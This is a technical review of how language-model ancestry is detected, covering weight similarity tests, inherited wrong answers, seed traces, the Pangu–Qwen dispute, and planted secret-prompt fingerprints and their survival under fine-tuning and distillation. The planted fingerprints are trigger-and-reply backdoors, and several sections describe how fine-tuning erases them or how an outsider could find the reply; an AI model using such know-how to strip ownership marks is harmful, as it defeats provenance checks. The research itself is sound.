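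Unrelated pairs averaged close to 0 on both PCS and ICS, so CodeLlama's PCS of 0.533 is still strong evidence of ancestry. Chinese-Llama-2's ICS was also far above chance, though below the usual threshold of 0.5. CodeLlama's ICS, however, was close to that of an unrelated model. The averages for unrelated pairs come from other model families, so they are only a rough guide for Llama-2-7B.

ICS may fall faster because each of its products multiplies four matrices, counting the embeddings twice, and all of them have changed. If each matrix had a cosine of 0.533 with its original and the changes were unrelated, the product's cosine with its original would be only about 0.533⁴, or 0.08. ICS also uses only the last two layers, where fine-tuning usually changes a model most.

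The number of tokens doesn't explain the loss by itself. WizardMath had nearly five times as much further training as Vicuna, yet its weights stayed closer to the original. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer exception in Meditron-7B, a medical model trained on 48 billion further tokens. Its PCS of 1.000 and ICS of 0.982 were both well above the scores of Chinese-Llama-2 after 13 billion.

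Each model's developers chose their own data and learning rates, so the series is not a controlled experiment. Learning Chinese or programming may require larger changes than learning to answer medical questions in English, but nobody has separated the effect of the subject from the effect of the training settings. The last two rows aren't independent, because Llemma's developers started from CodeLlama.

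### How far the weights moved

A cosine can be converted into a distance if the change is at right angles to the original weights. The original weights and the change then form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new weights form the long side. If the change is r times the size of the original,

cosine = 1/√(1 + r²), so r = √(1/cosine² − 1).

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to a change about 0.06 times the size of the original weights, and 0.928 corresponds to 0.40. For CodeLlama's 0.533, the change would be larger than the original weights, at 1.6 times their size. If training also shrank the original weights, a smaller change could produce the same cosine, down to a minimum of √(1 − cosine²), or 0.85 times the original size.

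These distances are only as reliable as the PCS scores, and published scores for the same models disagree:

| Descendant | PCS in Zhang, Liu and colleagues | PCS in Tang and colleagues | PCS in Li, Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 0.025 | 0.9996 | 1.000 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.011 | 0.533 | 0.686 |

The very low scores that Zhang, Liu and colleagues report probably reflect misaligned weights. They describe flattening all the weights into vectors, whereas Tang and colleagues first align the corresponding parameters. Adding even one token to the vocabulary enlarges the embedding table, so in a single flattened list every later weight is compared with the wrong one. This would explain why PCS seemed to collapse after only 1.8 billion tokens in the original REEF paper. Misalignment doesn't explain the gap between 0.533 and 0.686, which would put the right-angle estimate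 for CodeLlama anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6.

CodeLlama's features may appear so similar to the original's partly because REEF and TrFP used ordinary English text as prompts. Further training on code may have had little effect on how the model processes English. Similarity on code could well be lower.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found another sign that features persist. They trained a small classifier on the features of Llama-2-7B and applied it, unchanged, to other models. It was about 80% accurate on descendants such as Chinese-Llama-2 and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral-7B. The classifier depends on each feature's position, so the descendants must have kept much of the original arrangement, which a high CKA score alone wouldn't show.

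### Pruned and reordered models

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing some of its weights. Sheared-LLaMA pruned Llama-2-7B to versions with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, trained these further and then fine-tuned them on chat conversations. Tang and colleagues measured PCS values of only 0.023 and 0.030 immediately after pruning, and these hardly changed during the later training. Pruning had removed whole rows and columns, so PCS could no longer match most of the remaining weights with their counterparts.

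| Test | Scores for the six pruned models |
|---|---|
| PCS | 0.022 to 0.030 |
| ICS | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| REEF | 0.42 to 0.9992 |
| AttnDiff | 0.990 to 0.995 |
| TrFP | 0.88 to 0.9996 |

The top scores for REEF and TrFP look like a mistake. Both belong to the chat version of the 2.7-billion-weight model, and the model it was trained from scored only 0.67 on REEF and 0.91 on TrFP. Chat training is unlikely to have made a pruned model almost identical to Llama-2-7B, and the PCS, ICS and AttnDiff scores barely changed between the two versions. Without the chat model, every TrFP score was still at least 0.88, well above the method's average for unrelated models.

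MDIR, the test from *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), can find ancestry that PCS misses by reconstructing which parts of one model match which parts of another. It linked Llama-3.2-1B to the larger Llama-3.1-8B with a p-value (the estimated probability of so strong a match by chance) of 10^−6,918. The reconstruction also indicated that pruning had kept about half of the channels. The exact exponent means little because it depends on assumptions about what chance would produce, but the pattern of retained channels is persuasive by itself.

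Reordering a model's parameters lowers PCS without removing or retraining any of them. Tang and colleagues shuffled the neurons, attention dimensions and features of two models, and made matching changes elsewhere so that each model still computed the same function.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B after all three shuffles | Llama-3.1-8B after all three shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| ICS | 1.000 | 1.000 |
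| REEF | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| TrFP | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The scores just below 1 come from rounding. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested reordering and reported an ICS of only 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, though two other models kept at least 0.98. Reordering shouldn't change the products that ICS compares, so the low score is more likely to come from a problem in the calculation than from a real loss.

Reordering also leaves a weight matrix's spectrum unchanged. The spectrum describes how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and its shape can serve as a fingerprint. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) summarise that shape with one number per matrix. In their example, Llama-3.1 and its further-trained descendant Tulu-3 both have a value of about 2.85, while Llama-2's value is clearly different. They conclude that pretraining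 largely determines the shape and that later training barely changes it.

### Inherited mistakes

PCS, ICS, REEF and TrFP all require the suspect model's weights or features, but a company that sells access to a model usually returns only text. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) search that text for mistakes that a descendant has inherited.

Correct answers are poor fingerprints because any capable model may give them. Stemma therefore starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and specialist knowledge, and keeps only those that the source model answers wrongly. It rotates the four options so each appears once in every position, and keeps a question only if the source chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the rotations. It also drops questions on which an unrelated model usually makes the same mistake. From the rest, it selects 40 that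 combine a confident wrong answer from the source with little agreement from the unrelated model.

The tester puts these questions to the suspect in all four rotations and counts how often it gives the source's wrong answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was the source:

| Suspect | Same answer on 40 random questions | Same answer on 40 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a descendant | 32 | 39 |
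| Qwen3-1.7B, not a descendant | 21 | 10 |

Ten matches out of 40 is what guessing among four options would give.

Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 across 56 models from the seven families that Tang and colleagues used. It recognised 87.8% of related pairs while falsely matching 1% of unrelated ones. In a separate trial, Zhang, Safronov and Martin ran models with different instructions and settings, and the AUC was 0.995.

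None of the four earlier answer-based tests exceeded an AUC of 0.67 in the main comparison, but mismatched prompt formats put them at a disadvantage. The tester often prepared the questions with plain prompts, while many suspect models received them in a chat format. When every model got plain prompts, one of the earlier tests had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965). At a 1% false-positive rate, Stemma still recognised more related pairs, 89.8% against at most 81.6% for the earlier tests.

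Stemma's overall score covers fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions together, so it doesn't show how well inherited mistakes survive training on hundreds of billions more tokens. The distilled versions started from the source's own weights, so their results aren't evidence about students trained only on a teacher's answers. Further training on exam questions could correct the mistakes that Stemma relies on. Zhang, Safronov and Martin acknowledge that somebody who knew where the questions came from could deliberately change the model's answers.

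### A trace from before training

Before training begins, a program uses a number called a seed to generate a network's random initial weights. Li, Tong and colleagues claim that these weights leave a trace that lasts through training. They gave untrained models random sequences of tokens and recorded which token each model predicted next. One model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token for 10.2% of the sequences, although its vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. Changing the seed changed which token was predicted most often.

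Their explanation begins with the activation function, a step in each neuron that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. The outputs therefore don't average out to zero, which gives the features of every input a shared component whose direction depends on the random weights. Attention then averages over many tokens, which cancels much of what differs between inputs and leaves the shared part. In a simplified network, the features of different inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 after one feed-forward step and 0.98 after averaging.

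SeedPrint, the resulting test, gives two models the same random inputs and picks out the final-layer features that are unusually high in both. For each of these features, it measures the correlation between the two models' values across the inputs, then compares these correlations with those from random numbers. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a match.

Li, Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models from four seeds, using the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. They then trained one model further on either children's stories or code, both very different from the web text it had learned from.

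| Comparison | p-values | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models with different seeds | 0.34 to 0.68 | No |
| An untrained model and its trained version | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 | Yes |
| An untrained model and a trained model from another seed | 0.035 to 0.49 | No |
| A trained model and its descendant after stories or code | Below 10⁻⁶⁸ | Yes |
| A trained model and one from another seed after stories or code | 0.73 to 0.94 | No |

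The second row is the best evidence that something from the initial weights survives, because the untrained model contains no traces of training. The much smaller p-values in the fourth row come from comparing two trained models, which may also share traces of their common training.

Li, Tong and colleagues conclude that identical data and order don't make models with different seeds look alike, but each pair in the third row includes an untrained model. In the last row, the trained model from another seed had received its original data in a different order. A stricter control would compare two trained models that differ only in their seeds.

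The code experiment was also harder for REEF, which gave the true descendant a score of 0.557 and the unrelated model 0.580. PCS gave them 0.585 and 0.301, respectively. Li, Tong and colleagues count this as a failure for PCS, although it scored the true descendant higher.

Evidence from larger models is weaker. SeedPrint matched Llama-2-7B with every descendant tested, but the p-value rose from about 10^−41 for the finance model to 0.0005 for Meditron and 0.002 for CodeLlama. If these p-values are accurate, about one in 500 unrelated models would match as well as CodeLlama did, which makes such a match weak evidence for an owner who screens thousands of models. These comparisons also start from the finished Llama-2-7B, so they can't show that the surviving trace dates from before its training.

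The order of the training data may leave its own trace. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models that differed only in their initial weights or only in data order, then tested whether a classifier could tell their writing apart at six stages between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens. It concludes that developers are unlikely to eliminate such differences because they can rarely hold every other condition constant for long enough.

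### Refusal directions

Safety training gives many language models a characteristic internal response to harmful requests. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, subtract a model's average features for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones and use the direction of the difference as a fingerprint. The fingerprint identified the right family for all 76 descendants they tested. Fingerprints of fully fine-tuned models had cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.93 with those of their sources, while similarities between unrelated models were close to zero. Pruning weakened the fingerprint most. A pruned descendant of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.3 with other descendants. A distilled descendant scored between 0.53 and 0.63 with the unpruned ones, and breaking a model's safety training lowered its score to about 0.5.

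### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 72 billion weights. Such a model has many alternative feed-forward parts and uses only some of them for each token. A developer can make one by duplicating the feed-forward parts of an ordinary model and training it further, a method called upcycling. Four days after the release, a group called HonestAGI publicly alleged, on the basis of a weight-based fingerprint, that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

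*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple test. It calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices at every layer, which gives four curves across the depth of the model. It then puts the curves on a common scale and correlates each with the matching curve from another model. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

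Yoon and colleagues also found similar curves in the feed-forward weights. They showed that the attention curves changed little in several known descendants, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller model. Further evidence came from Huawei's published code, which contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

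Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model. It described Pangu as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported, and said it had followed the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

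The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and Huawei more or less concedes this in its statement. The notice is little evidence that Huawei reused the weights, because a company can train a new model using somebody else's code.

The correlation of 0.927 is suspicious but far from proof. Models within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so the margin is small, and 12 models are too few to estimate how often an unrelated pair would score this high. Li, Tong and colleagues later ran the same test. After further training on children's stories, a model from a different seed scored 0.950 with the source, higher than Pangu's score with Qwen. After training on code, a true descendant scored only 0.489. Those models were very small, and Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might not work below a billion weights. Even so, the 0.950 score shows that a high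 correlation can arise without shared weights.

Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, almost 19 times as many as Llemma's 700 billion. Yoon and colleagues cite the match as proof that their fingerprint survives this much training, but it is proof only if Huawei built Pangu from the other model, as they allege. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the match is a false positive. The weights of Pangu and its alleged source are public, so a test such as MDIR, which checks for matches between individual parts of the weight matrices, would provide much stronger evidence either way.

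## Fingerprints planted on purpose

The match between Pangu and Qwen was hard to interpret because nobody knew how often unrelated models look so alike. An owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a fingerprint before releasing a model. The simplest way is to train the model to give a set reply to a secret prompt. Fine-tuning can break the link between prompt and reply, and published tests disagree widely about how easily this happens.

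### Secret prompts and set replies

Instructional Fingerprinting (IF), a 2024 scheme, uses secret prompts made of Japanese, Classical Chinese and random characters. The owner fine-tunes the model to give the same reply to all of them, mixing in ordinary instructions so that it otherwise behaves as before. Sun, Chen and colleagues rebuilt IF for a comparison in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), using eight secret prompts, eight similar-looking prompts that should not produce the reply, and 112 ordinary instructions. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret prompts and looks for the reply. This doesn't require access to the weights, whereas checking for the frequency-based mark of Tang, Chen and colleagues does.

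The fingerprint success rate is the share of secret prompts that still work:

success rate = secret prompts that produce the set reply / all secret prompts.

With eight prompts, each failure lowers the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, so seven successes give a rate of 87.5%. Even a low rate can be good evidence of origin, because an unrelated model would almost never give the set reply to a random string. Under the usual rule for IF, a single match among the eight is therefore treated as proof of origin.

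The success rate measures robustness, so an owner has to check uniqueness separately. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*, confirmed that their two models scored 0% before they planted the fingerprints. But a model marked with IF may also give the set reply to prompts its owner never chose. Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PREE*, tried new prompts of the same odd kind, and every one produced that reply. Somebody who knows how IF works could therefore discover the reply without knowing the owner's prompts.

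### Near zero in one study, nearly perfect in another

PREE is also the name of a scheme that Yue and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning better than IF. Each secret prompt starts with an invented source, such as a medieval archive, and continues with a question about a place. The reply is always "Virendale", which is not a real place. PREE plants the replies by editing the weights directly. For a weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer, it looks for a change Δ that makes

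‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

as small as possible. K₁ holds the features that the secret prompts bring to the layer, and V₁ holds the outputs that lead to the set reply. K₀ and V₀ are the layer's inputs and existing outputs for 10,000 facts from Wikipedia, so the second term keeps the edit from disturbing what the model already knows.

Yue and colleagues compared PREE with IF and with Chain & Hash, which uses ordinary questions as secret prompts and picks each reply with a cryptographic function. They then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models with LoRA until the loss stopped falling.

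| Further training | IF, both models | Chain & Hash, Llama-3-8B | PREE, Llama-3-8B | PREE, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| 1,000 examples | 0% | 20% | 64% | 98% |
| ShareGPT (6,000 chats) | 0% | 0% | 51% | 98% |
| Dolly (15,000 instructions) | 0% | 0% | 54% | 97% |
| Alpaca (52,000 instructions) | 0% | 0% | 57% | 97% |

Chain & Hash never worked on Qwen2.5, so its 0% doesn't show that training erased the fingerprint. IF was gone after 1,000 training examples, while PREE survived about as well after 52,000 as after 6,000. The number of planted replies had a less regular effect. After the Alpaca training, Qwen2.5 kept 97% of 100 planted replies, 59% of 250 and 92% of 500. Yue and colleagues don't explain the dip at 250, but it suggests that a single run can be unreliable.

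Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, report much better retention for prompts at least as strange as IF's. To mark each customer's copy of a model differently and quickly, they use a separate network that takes a description of a secret prompt and its reply, and produces a low-rank weight correction that makes the model give that reply to that prompt. They fine-tuned ten working copies of each of 15 models for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, and the fingerprint survived in 146 of the 150 copies. Two of the four lost fingerprints were in models with 7 billion weights, although they say that small models are slightly more vulnerable.

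The study uses a much looser definition of survival than an exact match. For each copy, the researchers collected 100 answers to the secret prompt and 100 answers to a plain request for the fingerprint message. They scored how closely each answer resembled the set reply and counted the fingerprint as present if the two groups' scores differed significantly (p below 0.05). If only five of the 100 answers to the secret prompt were correct, and no other answer in either group resembled the reply at all, the p-value would be about 0.02 and the fingerprint would pass, even though its success rate by the ordinary measure would be 5%. A model without the fingerprint might also answer the secret prompt, which is a garbled string, differently from a plain request, and the study reports no test of such a model.

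### What could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in nearly every setting that might matter.

| | PREE | Prompt2Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 15 Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral models, up to 7 billion weights |
| How the fingerprint got in | LoRA training for IF, direct edits for PREE | Generated low-rank corrections |
| Data for later training | Four sets of instructions and chats | Alpaca instructions or ChatDoctor medical conversations |
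| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.00002 |
| When training stopped | When the loss levelled off | After three passes |
| Later updates | LoRA | Not stated |
| Success | Exact reply | Significant difference in similarity |

Neither study gives the number of training steps, but the low learning rate and short training in *Prompt2Fingerprint* are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate and also made three passes through Alpaca, yet their LoRA-planted IF fingerprint in Qwen2.5-3B fell from eight working prompts to none.

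Whether a fingerprint survives fine-tuning can depend heavily on how the owner plants it. Xu, Yan and colleagues put the same IF fingerprint into WizardMath-7B, once by training all the weights and once with LoRA, and then fine-tuned both models identically. After fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly, the fingerprint planted by training all the weights still had a success rate of 100%, while the one planted with LoRA had 0%. The use of LoRA may well explain IF's collapse in the PREE study, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that it may have weakened the fingerprint.

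But LoRA-planted fingerprints don't always fade. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, IF fingerprints planted with LoRA kept a success rate of 100% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and at least 80% after Dolly, so the base model must matter too. Prompt2Fingerprint's marks were also low-rank, so the difference between full and low-rank planting can't explain why they lasted.

The type of data seems to matter more than the number of examples. In experiments by Xu, Yan and colleagues, 10,000 Alpaca instructions left the fully trained WizardMath fingerprint intact, while 3,000 ShareGPT chats erased every working prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprint Vector*, suggest that these chats have a stronger effect because they are long and have several turns. But in their own nearly identical experiment, with the same software and two passes through the data, the fully trained IF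 fingerprint in WizardMath stayed at 100% after ShareGPT. The two papers have the same first author, and neither explains the discrepancy.

A second scheme, UTF, builds its prompts and replies from tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues planted UTF by training all the weights, and none of the prompts worked after any of the later fine-tuning runs. When Xu, Yan and colleagues planted it with LoRA, up to 55% of the prompts still worked. IF showed the opposite pattern, so full training isn't reliably the more durable method.

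The measure of success, the planting method and the base model could together account for most of the conflict. Researchers could easily check the effect of the measure by counting exact replies from Prompt2Fingerprint's fine-tuned models. None of these studies varied only the stopping rule or only the number of steps, and none compared LoRA with full updates in the later training. All the studies that specify their method for that training used LoRA, so there is little evidence about an adversary who retrains every weight.

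### Do unnatural prompts fade faster?

Yue and colleagues attribute the failure of IF and Chain & Hash to overfitting on odd pairs of prompts and replies. Sun and colleagues similarly describe such pairs as memories isolated from the model's ordinary behaviour. This explanation is reasonable, but isolation could also protect a fingerprint. Ordinary training data never exercises the link between a secret prompt and its reply, so training doesn't repair the link when the weights shift, but it also doesn't teach the model to answer the prompt differently.

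The evidence for the idea is mixed. PREE's prompts are somewhat more natural than IF's, with a perplexity of 276 against 464 (perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text). But when Yue and colleagues kept the same editing method and replaced their carefully selected openings with random ones written by ChatGPT in ordinary prose, the success rate fell to between 25% and 33% after fine-tuning on the three larger datasets. Scalable Fingerprinting also uses ordinary instructions as its secret prompts. Sun and colleagues found that none of its 1,024 prompts worked after any of four fine-tunings.

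The CTCC scheme did much better in the same comparison. Its secret cue is a particular relation between turns of a conversation, such as a contradiction, and its model still gave the set reply in all 95 test conversations after each fine-tuning. That model had learned a general rule from 461 examples, whereas IF's had memorised eight strings. A general rule may therefore protect a fingerprint more than natural wording does, but a proper test would use the same planting method and number of examples for both.

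### A fingerprint in the shape of an answer

In PROSE, a scheme that Sun and colleagues propose, the owner trains the model to end its answers on a chosen subject, such as mathematical word problems, with particular sentence structures. The scheme uses no secret prompts. "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" count as the same structure. A program recognises the structure by converting each sentence into a graph of what acts on what, then replacing specific words and numbers with general categories.

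For each subject, Sun and colleagues defined four sentence structures and had another language model write answers whose final sentence used one of them. They kept 500 answers that matched closely enough, added 500 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned the model on both with LoRA. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new questions in the subject, and a language model judges whether the final sentence of each answer has one of the structures. The test is positive if at least 22 answers do.

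The threshold comes from three unmarked models, none of which matched on any of 100 maths questions. A true match rate as high as 2.95% would still produce no matches in 5% of such trials, so Sun and colleagues take 2.95% as the upper limit. A standard inequality then says that a model with this rate has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5 matches,

which rounds up to 22. The calculation assumes that answers to different questions are nearly independent. It doesn't suit the medical version, because the unmarked models matched on 6, 7 and 10 of 100 medical questions. Starting from ten matches would raise the threshold to about 35. Three models are also a small sample for a fingerprint made of ordinary sentence structures, which an unrelated model might favour by habit.

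Sun and colleagues fine-tuned marked versions of Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets, using LoRA:

| Further training | Maths fingerprint, matches in 100 | Medical fingerprint, matches in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 99 | 89 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 98 | 95 |
| WildChat (French conversations) | 99 | 91 |
| OpenMathInstruct (maths problems) | 87 | 87 |

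All of these scores are far above either threshold. The maths fingerprint lost most when the new data was also about maths, as one would expect if new answers gradually replace the marked style. But the medical fingerprint also scored lowest after maths training, and nobody fine-tuned it on medical data, which would be the more revealing test. PROSE didn't outlast CTCC in these experiments. A rival scheme that subtly favours certain words in maths answers passed its own test after only one of the four fine-tunings, so spreading a mark over a whole subject doesn't guarantee that it lasts.

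PROSE's advantage was clearest in distillation. Sun and colleagues trained students on 1,000 answers from the marked maths model and varied the share that answered maths questions.

| Share of maths questions | Student's matches in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 57 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 89 |
| 60% | 92 |
| 80% | 93 |

Fifty maths answers took the student well past the threshold in fewer than 50 training steps. All five rival schemes failed at every share. This is unsurprising for the schemes with secret prompts or cues, because a student that never sees the set reply has little chance to learn it. PROSE left no detectable mark at a 0% share, so the student learned the mark from the maths answers. These results don't settle whether students can also pick up unplanted traces from a teacher's answers.

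Every set had 1,000 answers, so the experiment can't show whether the share of maths answers or their number matters. In a set of a million, 50 maths answers would be only 0.005%. Sun and colleagues don't specify the student's starting weights. If the student started from the same base model as its teacher, the fingerprint may have been easier to inherit.

### Adding the fingerprint after fine-tuning

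An owner who sells several specialised versions of one model can avoid some of the fading by adding the fingerprint last. Xu, Liu and colleagues do this with subtraction and addition. They plant a fingerprint in the base model, subtract the original weights from the marked ones, and add the difference to each fine-tuned version:

marked version = fine-tuned version + λ × (marked base − original base).

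The number λ sets the fingerprint's strength and is normally 1. If a weight is 2.0 in the base model, 2.3 in the marked base and 1.7 in a chat version, the marked chat version gets 1.7 + 0.3, or 2.0. The owner trains the fingerprint once and can then add it to any number of versions.

This worked well on eight descendants of Llama-2-7B. The success rate for IF was 87.5% on six of them, the same as on the marked base. It was 100% on Vicuna and 62.5% on Tulu. Xu, Yan and colleagues instead train a LoRA correction on the base model and add it to the fine-tuned versions. The success rate was 100% on all eight versions they tried, which came from four model families.

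Adding the fingerprint last protects it from the owner's fine-tuning, but not from anyone else's. The two studies tested this by using LoRA to fine-tune fingerprinted versions of WizardMath. The table gives the success rates for IF. The full-training columns come from Xu, Liu and colleagues, and the LoRA columns come from Xu, Yan and colleagues.

| Later training | Full training, planted directly | Full training, added from base | LoRA, planted directly | LoRA, added from base |
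|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 70% |
| Alpaca, 10,000 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 90% |
| Dolly, 10,000 | 100% | 62.5% | 0% | 50% |
| ShareGPT, 3,000 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 | 100% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

A fingerprint trained with full fine-tuning was less durable when transferred from the base model to WizardMath than when planted in WizardMath directly, but a LoRA fingerprint was more durable when transferred. Neither study explains why the results differed.

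On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the fingerprint added as a weight difference lasted better, with success rates of at least 87.5% after every later fine-tuning. But the model's average accuracy on ten standard tests fell from 59.3% to 42.6%, and on some of them it did no better than guessing. Planting the fingerprint directly did almost the same damage. In their survey, Xu and colleagues require a fingerprint to leave the model's abilities largely intact, and by that standard neither Mistral fingerprint is usable.

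## What a student picks up from a teacher's answers

PROSE's planted sentence structures reached distilled students because they appeared in the teacher's answers. A model's answers also contain habits that nobody planted, such as a preference for certain kinds of sentence. A student that learns to predict those answers word by word learns the habits along with the content, even if it shares no weights with its teacher.

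### Grammar as a signature

A part-of-speech signature describes how often a model uses certain grammatical patterns, whatever the words. To find the patterns, a program replaces each word with its part of speech and counts short sequences of these labels. For example, "The young director tells a simple story about a family" becomes

determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, noun.

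The ten labels contain seven overlapping sequences of four, the first of which is determiner, adjective, noun, verb. "An old bridge crosses a narrow river near the town" produces the same seven, although the only words it shares with the first sentence are "a" and "the". One sentence isn't enough to identify a model, but over hundreds of answers some models use certain sequences much more than others do. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) calls a sequence a "template" if it recurs often enough in a collection of texts.

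Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, used templates to trace each student to one of five possible teachers: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. The students were copies of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. They learned to summarise texts, answer questions or follow general instructions by training on a teacher's answers.

Simpler methods failed. Gemma gave much higher perplexities to summaries from its own student, even though a teacher might be expected to predict its student's writing especially well. Comparing the wording or meaning of student and teacher texts worked barely better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.52.

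For the template test, Wadhwa and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each teacher by the 50 most common four-label sequences in the teachers' texts, then applied it to the students' texts. The table compares it with classifiers that used either sequences of up to four words or BERT, an older language model. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Student's task | Templates | Word sequences | BERT |
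|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| Medical summaries | 71% | 68% | 55% |
| Film review summaries | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| CommonsenseQA questions | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| OpenBookQA questions | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| QuaRel questions | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| General instructions | 55% | 56% | 51% |

Wadhwa and colleagues give slightly different figures elsewhere for some tasks, such as 68% for medical summaries, but all are well above chance. Templates had a clear advantage on some tasks and almost none on others, so word choice also carries much of the teacher's trace.

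These accuracies presumably refer to single texts. A tester with hundreds of texts from one student could go by the classifier's most frequent answer, which should be more reliable unless the classifier keeps confusing the same two teachers. But the classifier always picks one of the five teachers, so the results don't measure how often it would wrongly link one of them to a student trained by some other teacher.

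### Students that claim to be their teachers

A tester can also ask a student model who made it. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong (2026) collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and removed every item that mentioned a model or an AI company. Zhong then used LoRA to fine-tune open models on each teacher's answers and asked them 22 questions about their identity, such as "who do you work for lol", eight times each.

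The base version of OLMo-3-32B identified itself as Claude in 52.8% of its replies after training on Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same questions. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it named GPT in 70.5% of replies. That figure overstates the effect of GPT-4o's answers, because the model named GPT in 25.6% of replies before any fine-tuning and in 45.5% after training on human answers. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

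Zhong suggests that the students had already learned to connect writing styles with names. Recent pretraining data contains a lot of AI-written text, often next to the name of the model that wrote it. Fine-tuning a student to write like Claude could therefore make it more likely to give Claude's name. The effect was larger in base models with more recent training data, which fits this explanation. Students also tended to name older, more widely discussed models than their actual teachers. For example, one student of Sonnet 4 identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

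If this explanation is right, what a model says its name is provides only weak evidence of distillation. A model might give the wrong name because of its pretraining data, and its developer can train it to give the right one. The ten instruction-tuned models that Zhong tested varied widely, and some showed almost no effect.

To test whether style was responsible, Zhong had GPT-4.1-mini remove the formatting from Sonnet 4's answers and rewrite them as caveman speech, with sentences such as "Brazil have many cities". Zhong then used the rewritten answers to train the three instruction-tuned students that had shown the largest effects. In two of them, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its original 66 percentage points, so it may also have responded to the content. However, the rewriting changed both the style of the answers and the model that wrote them.

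### When one model imitates another

Other researchers then separated the style of the answers from the model that wrote them. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the same kind of everyday questions while imitating one another. In half of the runs the prompt named the model to imitate, and in the other half it gave three of that model's answers without naming it. The 36 runs covered every combination of three writers, two models for each to imitate, two kinds of prompt and three students.

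To measure style, the researchers trained a classifier that recognised the three teachers' ordinary answers with 82.1% accuracy.

| What changed | Compared with | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' writing, towards the imitated model | The same teacher's ordinary answers | +13.7 |
| Students' writing, towards the imitated model | Students of those ordinary answers | +10.6 |
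| Students' claims to be the imitated model | Students of those ordinary answers | +0.3 |
| Students' claims to be the model that wrote the answers | Students of human answers | +17.7 |

So a student could write more like Gemini and still call itself Claude. The writing features the classifier detected must differ at least partly from whatever led the students to claim an identity.

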